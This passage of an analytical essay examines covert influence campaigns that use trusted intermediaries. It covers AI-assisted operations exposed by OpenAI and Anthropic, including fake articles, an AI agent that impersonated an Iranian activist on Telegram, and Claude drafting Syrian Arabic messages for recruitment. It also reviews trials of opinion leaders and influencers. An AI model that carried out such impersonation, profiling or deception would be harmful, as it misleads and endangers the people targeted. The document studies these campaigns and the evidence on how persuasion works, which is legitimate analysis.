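BlackSeaNews describes a similar trick in Ecuador, where forged instructions led some schools to hold a ceremonial oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. Regional media treated it as a scandal, and the education minister condemned it. The oath to a foreign security contractor was probably meant to embarrass the government.

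The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some circulated online, and Antoniuk reports that a few of the false claims spread far enough for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could present as their own work. OpenAI therefore warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A sponsor that can't observe a priest's sermon also has difficulty verifying its own staff's work, and a language model makes it easier for staff to write a convincing report about work they never did.

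These false claims also make it harder to establish who ran Dark Clark. The operators claimed credit for a made-up story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's late leader. The operators may have belonged to Politology, or they may have been taking credit for its work. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not tell whether the same organisation was behind both. BlackSeaNews states that Politology ran the campaign, but the evidence does not establish this.

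"Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, deceived editors. Its operators invented seven journalists, whom The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes as Western personas. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles published under these names in about a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026.

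That total mixes different kinds of success. Middle East Monitor, a website based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and has since taken down their author pages. But another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear, so no editor was deceived. The total also includes articles that one outlet republished from another. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that does not show how many people read the articles.

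AI contributed more here than in Dark Clark. Darren Linvill, one of the two researchers who modelled influence campaigns as a contest over prominence, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. That is plausible, because editors at small outlets often judge unknown freelancers only by their pitch and draft. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire but could not identify the firm, so the client is also unknown.

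A video call is an obvious way to check a new contributor's identity, but a less reliable one than it used to be. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, whose users asked ChatGPT for guidance on face-swapping software and had it draft English emails to US state officials and policy analysts. The emails were written as if from employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a firm that claimed to be in Hong Kong, but the users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China rather than the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong. Some of the firm's LinkedIn profiles matched people on its "Our Team" page, so a recipient who looked up the sender would have found consistent details.

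OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The drafts show whom the users wanted to reach, but not whether any official replied. The users may have wanted to gather intelligence rather than change anyone's opinion.

False identities can also create the impression of public demand, as the invented letters to American legislators did. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors. They used ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now living in the United States, to talk about failures of American policy. OpenAI said the tactic appeared to be new. If a critic of China started criticising America because he thought his audience wanted it, he would look independent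 because he would believe he was acting independently.

The attempted recruitment in Syria used AI in a live deception. Anthropic found that an operator aligned with the Chinese government was looking for people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and Beijing calls these units terrorists. The operator gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used it to profile people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment.

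Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived, and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert, checking the deception for errors in dialect and military vocabulary. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, offered some contacts payment for reports on the units. Claude declined some requests, including one for covert interrogation. At least some people replied, but Anthropic's account does not establish that anyone agreed to spy.

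This was espionage, not an attempt to shape opinion, but a sponsor who wanted to win over village imams would need the same skills, and until recently would have had to employ people who spoke the dialect. Anthropic judged with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### Copies of trusted people

In the clearest case of copying, the sponsor took over an Iranian activist's identity. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, and its political wing. The operators had an AI agent clone the activist's personal Telegram account and learn his writing style from about 8,400 of his posts. They told the agent, in Persian, that it was now the activist. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who to Anthropic's knowledge did not realise that AI was involved.

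The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also sent an invented breaking news story to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic could see this work directly, which makes it better evidence than a boast to a superior. It is unknown what the contacts believed or did as a result. Some may have been in danger whatever they believed, because Iranian authorities could use files on their political views against them if they obtained those files.

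Impersonating an intermediary avoids most of the difficulties described in the previous two sections, because the sponsor doesn't have to persuade the real person, pay them or check that they keep a bargain. But the imitation depends on a large body of their writing, and a parish priest who has posted little online leaves much less to imitate. The people who know the intermediary best are also the most likely to notice a mistake, or to mention the conversation with the impersonator when they next see the real person.

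Deepfakes (AI-made video or audio of real people) do the same thing for a wider audience. The documented deepfakes of doctors and clergy mostly aim to make money. In 2024 the medical journal *The BMJ* described fake videos in which Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, seemed to promote a treatment for high blood pressure. In 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on TikTok videos altered to show David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health in Liverpool, promoting menopause supplements. The same year, Father Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest in Minnesota with a large online following, warned his audience about AI-made videos of himself.

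Political examples more often involve people the audience doesn't know. In 2025 researchers described a fake video from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload. The video combined real footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, with a cloned voice to make her seem to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD party. Few German viewers would have recognised her, so the video relied on the authority of a university researcher rather than on personal trust. There seems to be no well-documented case of a political sponsor impersonating a parish priest to his own congregation or a family doctor to her own patients.

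Fraudsters often impersonate professionals. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted people who had already lost money to other scammers. Its operators invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's internet crime centre, and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association membership cards. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded fees in advance. Their messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify these losses, but the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that posed as law enforcement and also ran romance, investment and gambling schemes.

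Fraud and political influence use many of the same techniques, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A fraudster needs a few people to pay once, and loses little if they discover the truth the next day. A political sponsor usually needs many people to hold a belief until they vote, and a deepfake of a doctor may do the cause more harm than good if the real doctor denounces it days before the vote. However, a sponsor who only wants to cause confusion just before an election has much the same needs as a fraudster.

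### What the Breakout ratings measure

OpenAI and Anthropic rated most of these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Category | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | 5 | A member of the European Parliament responded to the story |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | 4 | Established outlets published them |
| Radio Lengo Songo | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated on Telegram and by local outlets |
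| UAE-linked operation | 3 | Activity on several platforms, without confirmed wider attention or policy effects |
| International Burke Institute | 3 (lower end) | Several platforms, with some signs of a real audience |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | 2 | Few views, likes or replies |
| Cloned Telegram account | 2 | The network's own media and accounts spread the content |

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5. The rating reflects the operation's most successful story and does not mean that the Social Research Center's 60 articles had many readers. The rating also depends on the reaction of one politician, who may already have been inclined to attack admirers of Bandera. The operation would have reached Category 6 if a government had adopted the proposed entry ban.

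By contrast, the Category 2 rating may understate the cloned Telegram account's influence, because it measures the whole network's public reach and barely counts private conversations. Thirty people who believe they are hearing from a friend could be more strongly affected than thousands who scroll past a post.

According to Bot Mutiny, which covers 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, because the scale used to rate the operations gives a higher score to anything that mainstream outlets repeat. The sample also includes only operations that used OpenAI's models and got caught. Still, Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own cases, where most content drew little or no authentic engagement and the widest real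 reach came through state media, including FM radio.

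## How far local leaders move the people who trust them

The Breakout Scale measures how far a message travels, but a campaign through intermediaries works only if people act on what their priest or doctor tells them. Researchers have measured this effect in randomised trials, nearly all run openly by health services, universities or schools. Some trials found large changes in behaviour and others found none.

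### Popular men in gay bars

Around 1990, the psychologist Jeffrey Kelly and his colleagues tested whether well-liked men could make safer sex the norm among customers of gay bars in small American cities. They trained these popular opinion leaders in four weekly 90-minute sessions with a lot of role play. Each leader agreed to recruit another leader and to have at least 14 casual conversations in which he recommended safer sex and described how he reduced his own risk. He wore a badge that matched posters around the bar, which gave friends a reason to ask about it.

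*HIV risk behavior reduction following intervention with key opinion leaders of population* (Kelly, St. Lawrence and colleagues, 1991) compared Biloxi, Mississippi, where the researchers ran an HIV-prevention programme through opinion leaders, with two similar cities. *Randomised, controlled, community-level HIV-prevention intervention for sexual-risk behaviour among homosexual men* (Kelly, Murphy and colleagues, 1997) tested the programme in eight cities. *Results of the NIMH Collaborative HIV/Sexually Transmitted Disease Prevention Trial* (2010) reports a much larger trial, named after the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which used the method in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe.

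| Trial | Where the leaders worked | What the comparison group received | Change in unprotected sex | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biloxi, 1991 | One city, compared with two others | Brochures and posters | Men reporting any in two months fell from 36.9% to 27.5%, with little or no change in the other cities | 3 to 6 months |
| Eight cities, 1997 | Four cities, compared with four others | Educational materials in bars | Average occasions in two months fell from 1.68 to 0.59, significantly more than in the other cities | 1 year |
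| NIMH, 2010 | Half of the venues in five countries | Testing, treatment, counselling and condoms, which the venues with leaders also had | Fell by about 33% in both groups | 2 years |

The fall in Biloxi was large, but the programme ran in only one city, so anything else that happened there in those months could be mistaken for its effect. Kelly's team later ran the programme in the two comparison cities and saw the same pattern, which makes a coincidence less likely. The 1997 trial compared more cities, but its analysis left out eight of the 16 communities the researchers had intended to include, according to the CDC's *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* (2022), an appraisal by the US public health agency. It also left out more than 30% of the men surveyed, because they were passing through or had an exclusive partner.

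In both trials the men reported their own behaviour, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Customers in the 1997 programme cities took more condoms from the dispensers in the bars, which offers some support for the men's accounts.

Kelly's model requires training 15% of the target population as opinion leaders, according to *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*. If each leader has 14 conversations, that is about two for every person in the community. A sponsor with 300 intermediaries in a region of a million people has recruited 0.03% of the population, so it depends on each of them addressing many people at once.

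### Why the five-country trial found no added benefit

The NIMH researchers recruited leaders in Chinese markets, Indian wine shops, Peruvian neighbourhoods, Russian trade-school dormitories and Zimbabwean villages. aidsmap's *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention* reports that 18,147 people took part. Over two years, everyone had three rounds of tests for HIV and other infections, with counselling after each round and a 45-minute interview about sex, alcohol and drugs. New sexually transmitted infections fell by about 20% whether or not the researchers had recruited leaders at a venue.

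The researchers had expected the leaders to make a difference. They suggested that the tests, interviews and counselling had changed behaviour so much that the leaders had little to add. This is plausible even though repeated interviews had little effect on voters in Erie County, because those interviewers did not offer medical tests or counselling. But the explanation is incomplete, because about two-thirds of the risky behaviour remained for the leaders to reduce. Genital herpes was rarer at venues with leaders in China and Russia, but the trial compared several infections in five countries, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance.

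The trial shows that leaders add little to intensive personal counselling. It leaves open what they achieve without it, because it did not compare them with the ordinary services in each country, which were much more limited. A covert sponsor's audience would usually have had no such counselling.

The setting may also matter. *Social and Structural HIV Prevention in Alcohol-Serving Establishments*, a review of programmes in several countries, found that popular opinion leaders seemed effective in American gay bars but not in British gay bars, Indian wine shops or Zimbabwean beer halls. It noted that the American bars had close-knit groups of customers who knew and often trusted one another. A village parish may be more like those bars than a wine shop is, but nobody has tested whether that similarity is enough to make opinion leaders effective there.

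A dispute over a British programme shows how hard it is to judge the method separately from the people carrying it out. Researchers recruited gay men to talk to others at gyms in central London, and found no significant effect on risky behaviour. Kelly objected that the British projects had omitted most of his method's core elements. Elford, Bolding and Sherr (2004), in *Popular opinion leaders in London*, replied that their design included all nine elements and that they had carried out seven. They blamed the failure on difficulty recruiting leaders and on barriers to conversation in the gyms. Only about one in five of the potential leaders they identified stayed throughout.

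Kelly may be right that London did not test his method at full strength. But predicting what a new campaign will achieve requires counting the recruits who drop out, and the London team's results are more useful for that. A covert sponsor can't easily supervise its recruits or openly hold weekly meetings, so it would probably lose at least as many recruits.

*Peer education improves uptake of sexual health services*, from aidsmap, reports that peer educators in Glasgow increased the use of a sexual health clinic, but that risky behaviour was lower only among men who had spoken to the educators several times. People may need to hear a difficult message repeatedly before acting on it, or cautious men may have been more willing to talk to the educators. The educators found it easier to discuss health services than safer sex, so their embarrassment may have limited what they passed on.

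### Doctors who follow a respected colleague

Hospital records allow a stricter test because they show what doctors did, not just what they said. In the 1980s, a national guideline in Canada recommended that more women with a previous caesarean section attempt a vaginal birth. More than 80% of Ontario obstetricians surveyed agreed with it, and a third said they had changed their practice, but hospital records showed little change.

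Jonathan Lomas and colleagues then tried to spread the guideline through local doctors. In a trial published in 1991, they sent printed material to physicians at 16 community hospitals. At four of the hospitals, a doctor whom colleagues had named as influential also promoted the guideline for a year. At four others, physicians also received reviews of their own records, and the other eight received only the printed material. After 24 months, attempts at labour were 46% more common and vaginal births 85% more common where an influential doctor had promoted the guideline. The reviews of records had no effect.

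The trial involved 76 physicians. Its statistics overstate how certain the result is because the researchers analysed 3,552 patient records as if each were independent, but patients at the same hospital tend to receive similar treatment. If each hospital has m records and a share ρ of the variation lies between hospitals, the effective number of independent records is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m averages 222. If ρ were 5%, a figure used only for illustration, the 3,552 records would be equivalent to about 295 independent ones.

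*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a Cochrane review, collected 24 randomised trials of programmes that used opinion leaders. In the 18 trials with suitable data, these programmes increased doctors' and nurses' adherence to recommended practice by a median of 10.8 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points, and researchers typically measured them after a year. The median is about twice the 4.8-point improvement in prescribing from visits by outside educators, although the two figures come from reviews of different behaviours.

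Many of these programmes combined the leader with reminders, lectures or audits. Leaders working alone achieved a median of 9.15 points over no programme, but the middle half of those results ranged from slightly below zero to 15 points. Leaders picked by a few informants did about as well as those nominated by colleagues in surveys, with medians of 11 and 10 points. That suggests a survey may be unnecessary, but no trial compared the two methods directly. Most trials described the leaders' activities so poorly that Flodgren and colleagues could not tell which activities worked.

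A separate study, *Reducing HIV-related stigma and discrimination in healthcare settings*, measured hospital staff's attitudes to patients with HIV. Researchers trained opinion leaders at 20 hospitals and compared 880 staff there with 880 at 20 hospitals without them. Both groups received protective supplies. A year later, staff at the hospitals with leaders were less inclined to avoid these patients. The leaders had continued to hold fortnightly meetings after their training, so the lasting effect may depend on continued support.

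It is uncertain whether any of this improved patients' health, partly because patients also help decide their treatment. Flodgren and colleagues suggest that nurses in one trial may have failed to reduce epidurals during labour because many women considered an epidural the best pain relief. A sponsor who wins over a doctor faces the same obstacle if the patients already know what they want.

The doctors in the Lomas trial also agreed with the guideline from the start. Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, argued that information alone rarely changes medical practice, because doctors also respond to colleagues, rules, fees and patients. His opinion leaders seem to have persuaded doctors to act on a view they already held, which is easier than changing people's minds.

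### Students who oppose bullying

Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, ran the largest school trial in 56 New Jersey middle schools, with 24,191 students, over the 2012–13 school year. They mapped every school's social network, then randomly chose half of the schools for the programme. In each of those, they invited a random group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict in their own way. Paluck told CNN (2016) that the team wanted the message to come from students because students learn what is normal at their school by watching one another.

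The original article reported 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than in the comparison schools. *Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) reduced the figure to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. Accounts from the time of publication, such as *An anti bullying program that works big time* (Blattman, 2016), still give the higher figure. The trial is therefore only suggestive evidence that such a programme reduces conflict in an average school.

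The effect was stronger in groups where the random draw included more "social referents", the students who attracted the most attention from others. Because chance decided how many of them each group contained, the comparison is fairer than one between schools that picked their own leaders. Some of these students were at the centre of their school's conflicts. Being noticed seems to have mattered more than being well behaved, so a sponsor looking only for people with spotless reputations could overlook some of the most influential.

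### Doctors who speak to the public

People copy their peers on bullying and safer sex, but on vaccines most rely on doctors, whose views they can badly misjudge. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 90% intended to be vaccinated. When they asked 2,101 members of the public to guess this figure, the average answer was 57% and the most common was 50%.

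The researchers then showed a random half of these people three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of doctors' support were 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the other group's, and the share who intended to be vaccinated was about 3 points higher. From the summer until the study ended in November, people who had seen the charts were roughly 4 points more likely to report being vaccinated. By then any adult could easily get the vaccine, so the charts did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway within those months.

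The result depends on a real consensus among doctors, which a sponsor working against the vaccine would not have. But the same survey showed that the public already believed doctors were divided, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that journalists encourage this belief when they give equal time to both sides. A sponsor might therefore need only a handful of dissenting doctors to maintain it. The trial tested how to correct this belief, so it is unknown how large the effect of reinforcing it would be. According to CERGE-EI (2022), the Prague institute where Bauer works, he thinks people also wrongly see experts as divided on other issues, such as climate change.

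Emily Breza and colleagues tested individual doctors' messages on a much larger scale in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections* (2021). They paid Facebook to show short videos in which American doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. They randomised 820 counties to heavy or light coverage at Thanksgiving. The videos reached about 12 million users then and 23 million at Christmas. In the three days before each holiday, the distance people travelled was about one percentage point lower in counties with heavy coverage. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change. Recorded infections were 3.5% lower over two weeks in the postcode areas that received the videos.

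Most viewers had never met the doctor in the video, so the trial measured trust in doctors in general more than trust in a doctor they knew. A patient's own doctor might influence each listener more, but can speak to only a few thousand people.

### Clergy and their congregations

The influence of clergy is hard to measure because congregations and clergy choose each other. Many Protestant congregations hire their own pastor, and worshippers who dislike a pastor's politics can often go elsewhere. Eitan Hersh and Gabrielle Malina, in *Partisan Pastor* (2017), matched about 130,000 American religious leaders to voter records and found that clergy's party affiliation differed sharply by denomination. If a conservative pastor's congregation votes conservative, the pastor may have persuaded its members, or they may have hired someone who already agreed with them. Catholic bishops assign priests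 to parishes, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a bishop may try to send a priest where he will fit in.

A randomised trial avoids this difficulty. In north-western Tanzania, health services were offering free male circumcision, which reduces men's risk of catching HIV, but many Christians thought their religion opposed it. For *Educating religious leaders to promote uptake of male circumcision in Tanzania* (2017), Jennifer Downs and colleagues chose eight of 16 villages at random and invited the church leaders there to a one-day seminar on the medical and religious questions. During the campaign, 52.8% of eligible men and boys in those villages were circumcised, compared with 29.5% in the other eight.

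This is a very large effect for a day's teaching, although with only 16 villages its true size is uncertain. It was probably so large in large part because the health service had already removed the practical obstacles, leaving a religious doubt that a pastor was well placed to settle. A sponsor could exploit similar doubts, for example by getting priests to tell worshippers that a vaccine is sinful, but priests have no comparable authority on whether a trade treaty will raise wages.

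Evidence on clergy and vaccination is thinner. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts among American Christians* (2021), James Chu, Sophia Pink and Robb Willer showed 1,765 unvaccinated Christians an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines by Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health. People who also read about his Christian faith trusted medical experts more and were more willing to be vaccinated, especially if they were very religious. The experiment measured what people intended to do, and Collins was a famous scientist rather than their pastor.

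Pope John Paul II's visit to Brazil in October 1991 provided a natural experiment on how long such influence lasts, because he spoke against contraception while a national health survey was under way. Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul, in *Persuasion* (2017), compared people interviewed before and after the visit and estimated that the share intending to use contraception fell by more than 40%. Births rose nine months later, but in the long run the visit affected the timing of births without changing the total number. A local sermon on the same subject would probably have a smaller effect, because a parish priest attracts less attention than a pope.

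The closest evidence on voting comes from Germany before 1933, where the Catholic Church warned its members against the Nazi party. Jörg Spenkuch and Philipp Tillmann found in *Elite Influence?* (2018) that Catholics were far less likely than Protestants to vote for the party, even in otherwise similar places, and attributed much of the difference to the Church. Catholic resistance was weaker where the local priest openly sympathised with the Nazis. The Church also warned against the far left, but without the desired result, so the same priests could apparently sway their parishioners on one party and not on another.

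### From open trials to covert campaigns

None of these studies tested a hidden sponsor, so applying their results to one involves some guesswork. The leaders in most of the trials believed what they were saying, and often had training, printed material and an institution behind them. This support seems to matter. In Eswatini, Uganda and Zimbabwe, *Project ACCLAIM* found that working with community leaders alone changed attitudes to health and HIV less than also holding community events, with or without peer groups. A sponsor that has to stay hidden can't easily organise such events in its own name.

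Its recruits are also less likely to do the work. Father Bicu took the money and said nothing, and even in London, most of the openly recruited volunteers dropped out. If a community's leaders could change the behaviour of 10% of its members by all speaking up, but only one in five did, about 2% would change. The effect would be even smaller where people need to hear the message from several leaders.

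Deception does not directly weaken a message, because listeners can't discount a sponsor they don't know about, and a deceived priest may preach sincerely. But the message is vulnerable when its claim is false and other people can check it. The Czech doctors and the Tanzanian pastors relied on accurate information, and a patient who asked a second doctor would usually have heard the same advice. If a doctor repeated a sponsor's false claim, colleagues would contradict it.

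In party politics, local leaders face organised opponents and voters' old loyalties. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on average on which candidate Americans chose. Strangers delivered most of those messages, and a trusted priest might do better, but the Church's failure against the far left in Germany suggests that trust alone is not always enough. People are probably easier to persuade about an unfamiliar treaty than about a choice between parties they have supported for years.

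An out-of-character message from a local leader can be more persuasive than a typical one, or less. As an example of the first case, suppose a parishioner thinks a treaty is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Her priest rarely discusses politics, and she believes he would speak against a harmful treaty with probability 0.4 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, his warning raises her estimate that the treaty is harmful from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If she instead expected him to denounce nearly everything foreign, with probability 0.9 for a harmful treaty and 0.8 for a harmless one, the same warning would raise her estimate only to 53%.

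Suppose she sees a 20% chance that someone is paying the quiet priest to give the warning whether or not it is true. The probability that he gives it becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 if the treaty is harmful and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if it is harmless, so his warning raises her estimate only to 65%. A long-trusted person is valuable to a sponsor because this suspicion starts near zero. Reports that other priests have taken money raise suspicion of all priests, including those who never did.

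Newspaper endorsements provide some evidence for the first part of this reasoning. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found in *Media Bias and Influence* (2011) that endorsements moved American voters in the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns, but that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat moved them less than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. A sponsor would therefore gain most from intermediaries whom nobody expects to agree with it, but they are also likely to be the hardest to recruit.

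The priests who are easiest to recruit already share the sponsor's views, and often serve parishioners who do too. Their sermons may change few minds, but they could get people to act on a view they already hold, as the opinion leaders in Ontario did. In a vote as close as Moldova's 2024 referendum, getting more opponents of EU membership to turn out could have changed the result.

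## What paid influencers achieve

Companies pay influencers, trusted people who have built an audience by posting online, to recommend products. They can often trace individual sales to these payments, whereas nobody could say what each payment to a Moldovan priest achieved. Political campaigns now hire influencers too, and researchers have begun to test their effect in randomised trials.

### What marketers measure

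Marketers track a paid post from reach to engagement to sales. Reach is the number of people who see the post. Engagement is the number of visible reactions, such as likes, comments and shares. Companies usually trace sales by giving each influencer a unique discount code or link. They then calculate the return on spending as (revenue − cost) / cost, so a €100 payment that brings in €300 has a return of 2.

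Researchers have mostly studied engagement because likes are public and only the seller has the sales figures. Engagement is weak evidence of persuasion, since people also comment to disagree or to compliment the influencer's appearance, and someone who changes their mind may not react at all.

*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Leung, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examines how companies' spending on influencers affects engagement on Weibo, a Chinese platform. The influencers studied averaged 4.36 million followers. The American Marketing Association (2022) reports the paper's main estimate, that 1% more spending raises engagement by 0.457%. If that rate held over a larger range, doubling the budget would raise engagement by only about 37% (2<sup>0.457</sup> ≈ 1.37).

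Sponsors got more for their money from influencers who posted more original material. Moderately positive posts did better than lukewarm or gushing ones, so a sponsor who insists on lavish praise may get less for the money. Posts that featured the sponsor prominently also did better, but a sponsor who has to stay hidden can't use this approach.

### Small and large followings

*Revenue Generation Through Influencer Marketing* (Beichert, Bayerl and colleagues, 2024) draws on sales records from a large European fashion company that had given influencers 2,808 unique discount codes for Instagram posts. Customers used the codes to buy almost 1.9 million products, worth more than €17 million.

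Two of these posts illustrate the trade-off between the size of an audience and closeness to it. An influencer with 6,632 followers brought in €2,456, or €0.37 per follower. Another with 258,055 followers brought in €1,968, less than €0.01 per follower. The averages follow the same pattern:

| Accounts, by size of following | Average followers | Likes and comments per follower on earlier posts | Revenue per follower | Return on spending |
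|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 5,034 | 0.147 | €0.265 | 17.9 |
| Middle half | 22,135 | 0.073 | €0.080 | 6.0 |
| Largest quarter | 160,740 | 0.058 | €0.049 | 4.7 |

According to the paper, the largest accounts had 32 times as many followers as the smallest but brought in only about four times as much revenue. In a summary for marketers, Beichert, Bayerl and colleagues (2024) put the difference in revenue at six times and the difference in cost at 18 times. On either revenue figure, the small accounts brought in more for the money spent, although the researchers estimated the payments from industry sources.

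Small accounts seem to do better partly because their owners have more contact with each follower. Influencers of every size wrote an average of 15 to 18 replies under a sponsored post, or roughly one for every 300 followers of a small account and one for every 10,700 of a large one. Engagement on the five posts before the sponsored one accounted for about a third of the link between a larger following and lower revenue per follower. The rest could have other causes, such as large accounts attracting followers who are only mildly interested.

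The averages also overstate how well a typical post did. Half of the posts brought in €0.03 per follower or less, but the mean was almost €0.12 because a few brought in far more. A sponsor who hires a handful of small influencers could easily miss the few who produce most of the results.

Beichert and colleagues ran three field studies with 319 influencers in Germany and Britain, keeping the product and timing the same for everyone. Small accounts brought in 17 to 114 times as much revenue per follower as large ones, but the sums were tiny. In the first study, small accounts averaged about 1,000 followers and €0.008 in revenue per follower, which suggests that each influencer brought in roughly €8 in sales in return for a €20 voucher. Large accounts brought in about €4 each for €60 vouchers. The same rough calculation for the other two studies also gives less revenue than the payments were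 worth.

The researchers note that the brands in the field studies were much less well known than the fashion company. The company's influencers may therefore have mostly prompted people to buy from a brand they already liked, much as the opinion leaders in Ontario got doctors to act on a guideline they already accepted. A sponsor with an unfamiliar or unpopular message should expect results closer to those of the field studies.

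Recruiting on this scale would also put a covert sponsor in contact with many people who might reveal its role. The researchers contacted about 15,000 influencers to recruit 319. They accepted people in order of reply, so others may also have been willing to take part.

Broader reviews support the view that influencers can sell products, but they give less evidence of how much. Shailendra Pratap Jain, a marketing professor, said in the Foster School of Business' *Are Influencers Effective Marketers?* that the evidence had been scattered and contradictory. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Barari, Eisend and Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments that compared influencers with other kinds of endorsement, and found significant effects on both engagement and purchasing. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), a larger review of 251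 papers, found that purchasing depended most on the influencer's characteristics and way of communicating. Many experiments show people an invented post and ask what they would buy, but people may not buy what they say they would. *Influencer Marketing Unlocked* (Beichert, Kannan and Lanz, 2025) still counts measuring the return on investment among the industry's main difficulties.

### Creators who talk about politics

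The best political evidence comes from a trial during the 2024 US election campaign. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. One group received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly covered politics, a second for progressive-minded creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food, fashion or humour, and a third for creators who almost never mentioned politics. A control group received no recommendations.

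A programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid each of the mostly apolitical creators to make around ten videos over a year, in their own voice, on health, the economy, climate change or democracy. Its staff supplied topics and checked the content. Managers of the programme co-wrote the paper and had an interest in the result, but they had no access to the data, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance.

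Recommendations alone had a limited effect on what people watched, so the researchers also paid some participants $20 every two weeks if they could answer questions about their creators' videos. The main results concern these participants, who watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group.

Following the political creators raised the share of correct answers to questions about current politics by 19 percentage points, from 43% in the control group. Following the mostly apolitical creators raised it by about 10 points. Just before the election, followers of both types of creator were 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal on policy than people who followed the non-political creators. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

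Part of that gap arose because the non-political group had become slightly more conservative, perhaps from spending more time on social media while conservative content was doing well. The shift to the left was smaller when compared with the control group. On a combined index of political views, it was 0.08 standard deviations for followers of the political creators and 0.04 for followers of the mostly apolitical ones, too small to distinguish from zero.

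Followers of the political creators were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to report voting for Kamala Harris. Chmel and colleagues treat this result with caution because they found no similar effect on votes for Congress. Neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote or protest. Both increased donations to liberal rather than conservative causes by around 10 points. After the researchers corrected for making 94 comparisons, the gains in knowledge and the donations were the most reliable findings, while the changes in opinion were less certain.

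The mostly apolitical creators achieved their effects even though only about 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Participants also rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues estimate that just before the election, each political video from these creators did about three times as much to change how people felt about the parties as one from a political creator. However, any creator's first few political videos may have more effect than later ones, and the trial did not test this by having political creators post less.

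Text messages and emails on the same themes had little effect on how people felt about the parties. This suggests that the messenger matters, although reading a short newsletter also takes less attention than watching dozens of videos. The payments make the results harder to apply elsewhere. People who have to pass a quiz watch more closely than ordinary followers do, but they may feel less attached to a creator they did not choose.

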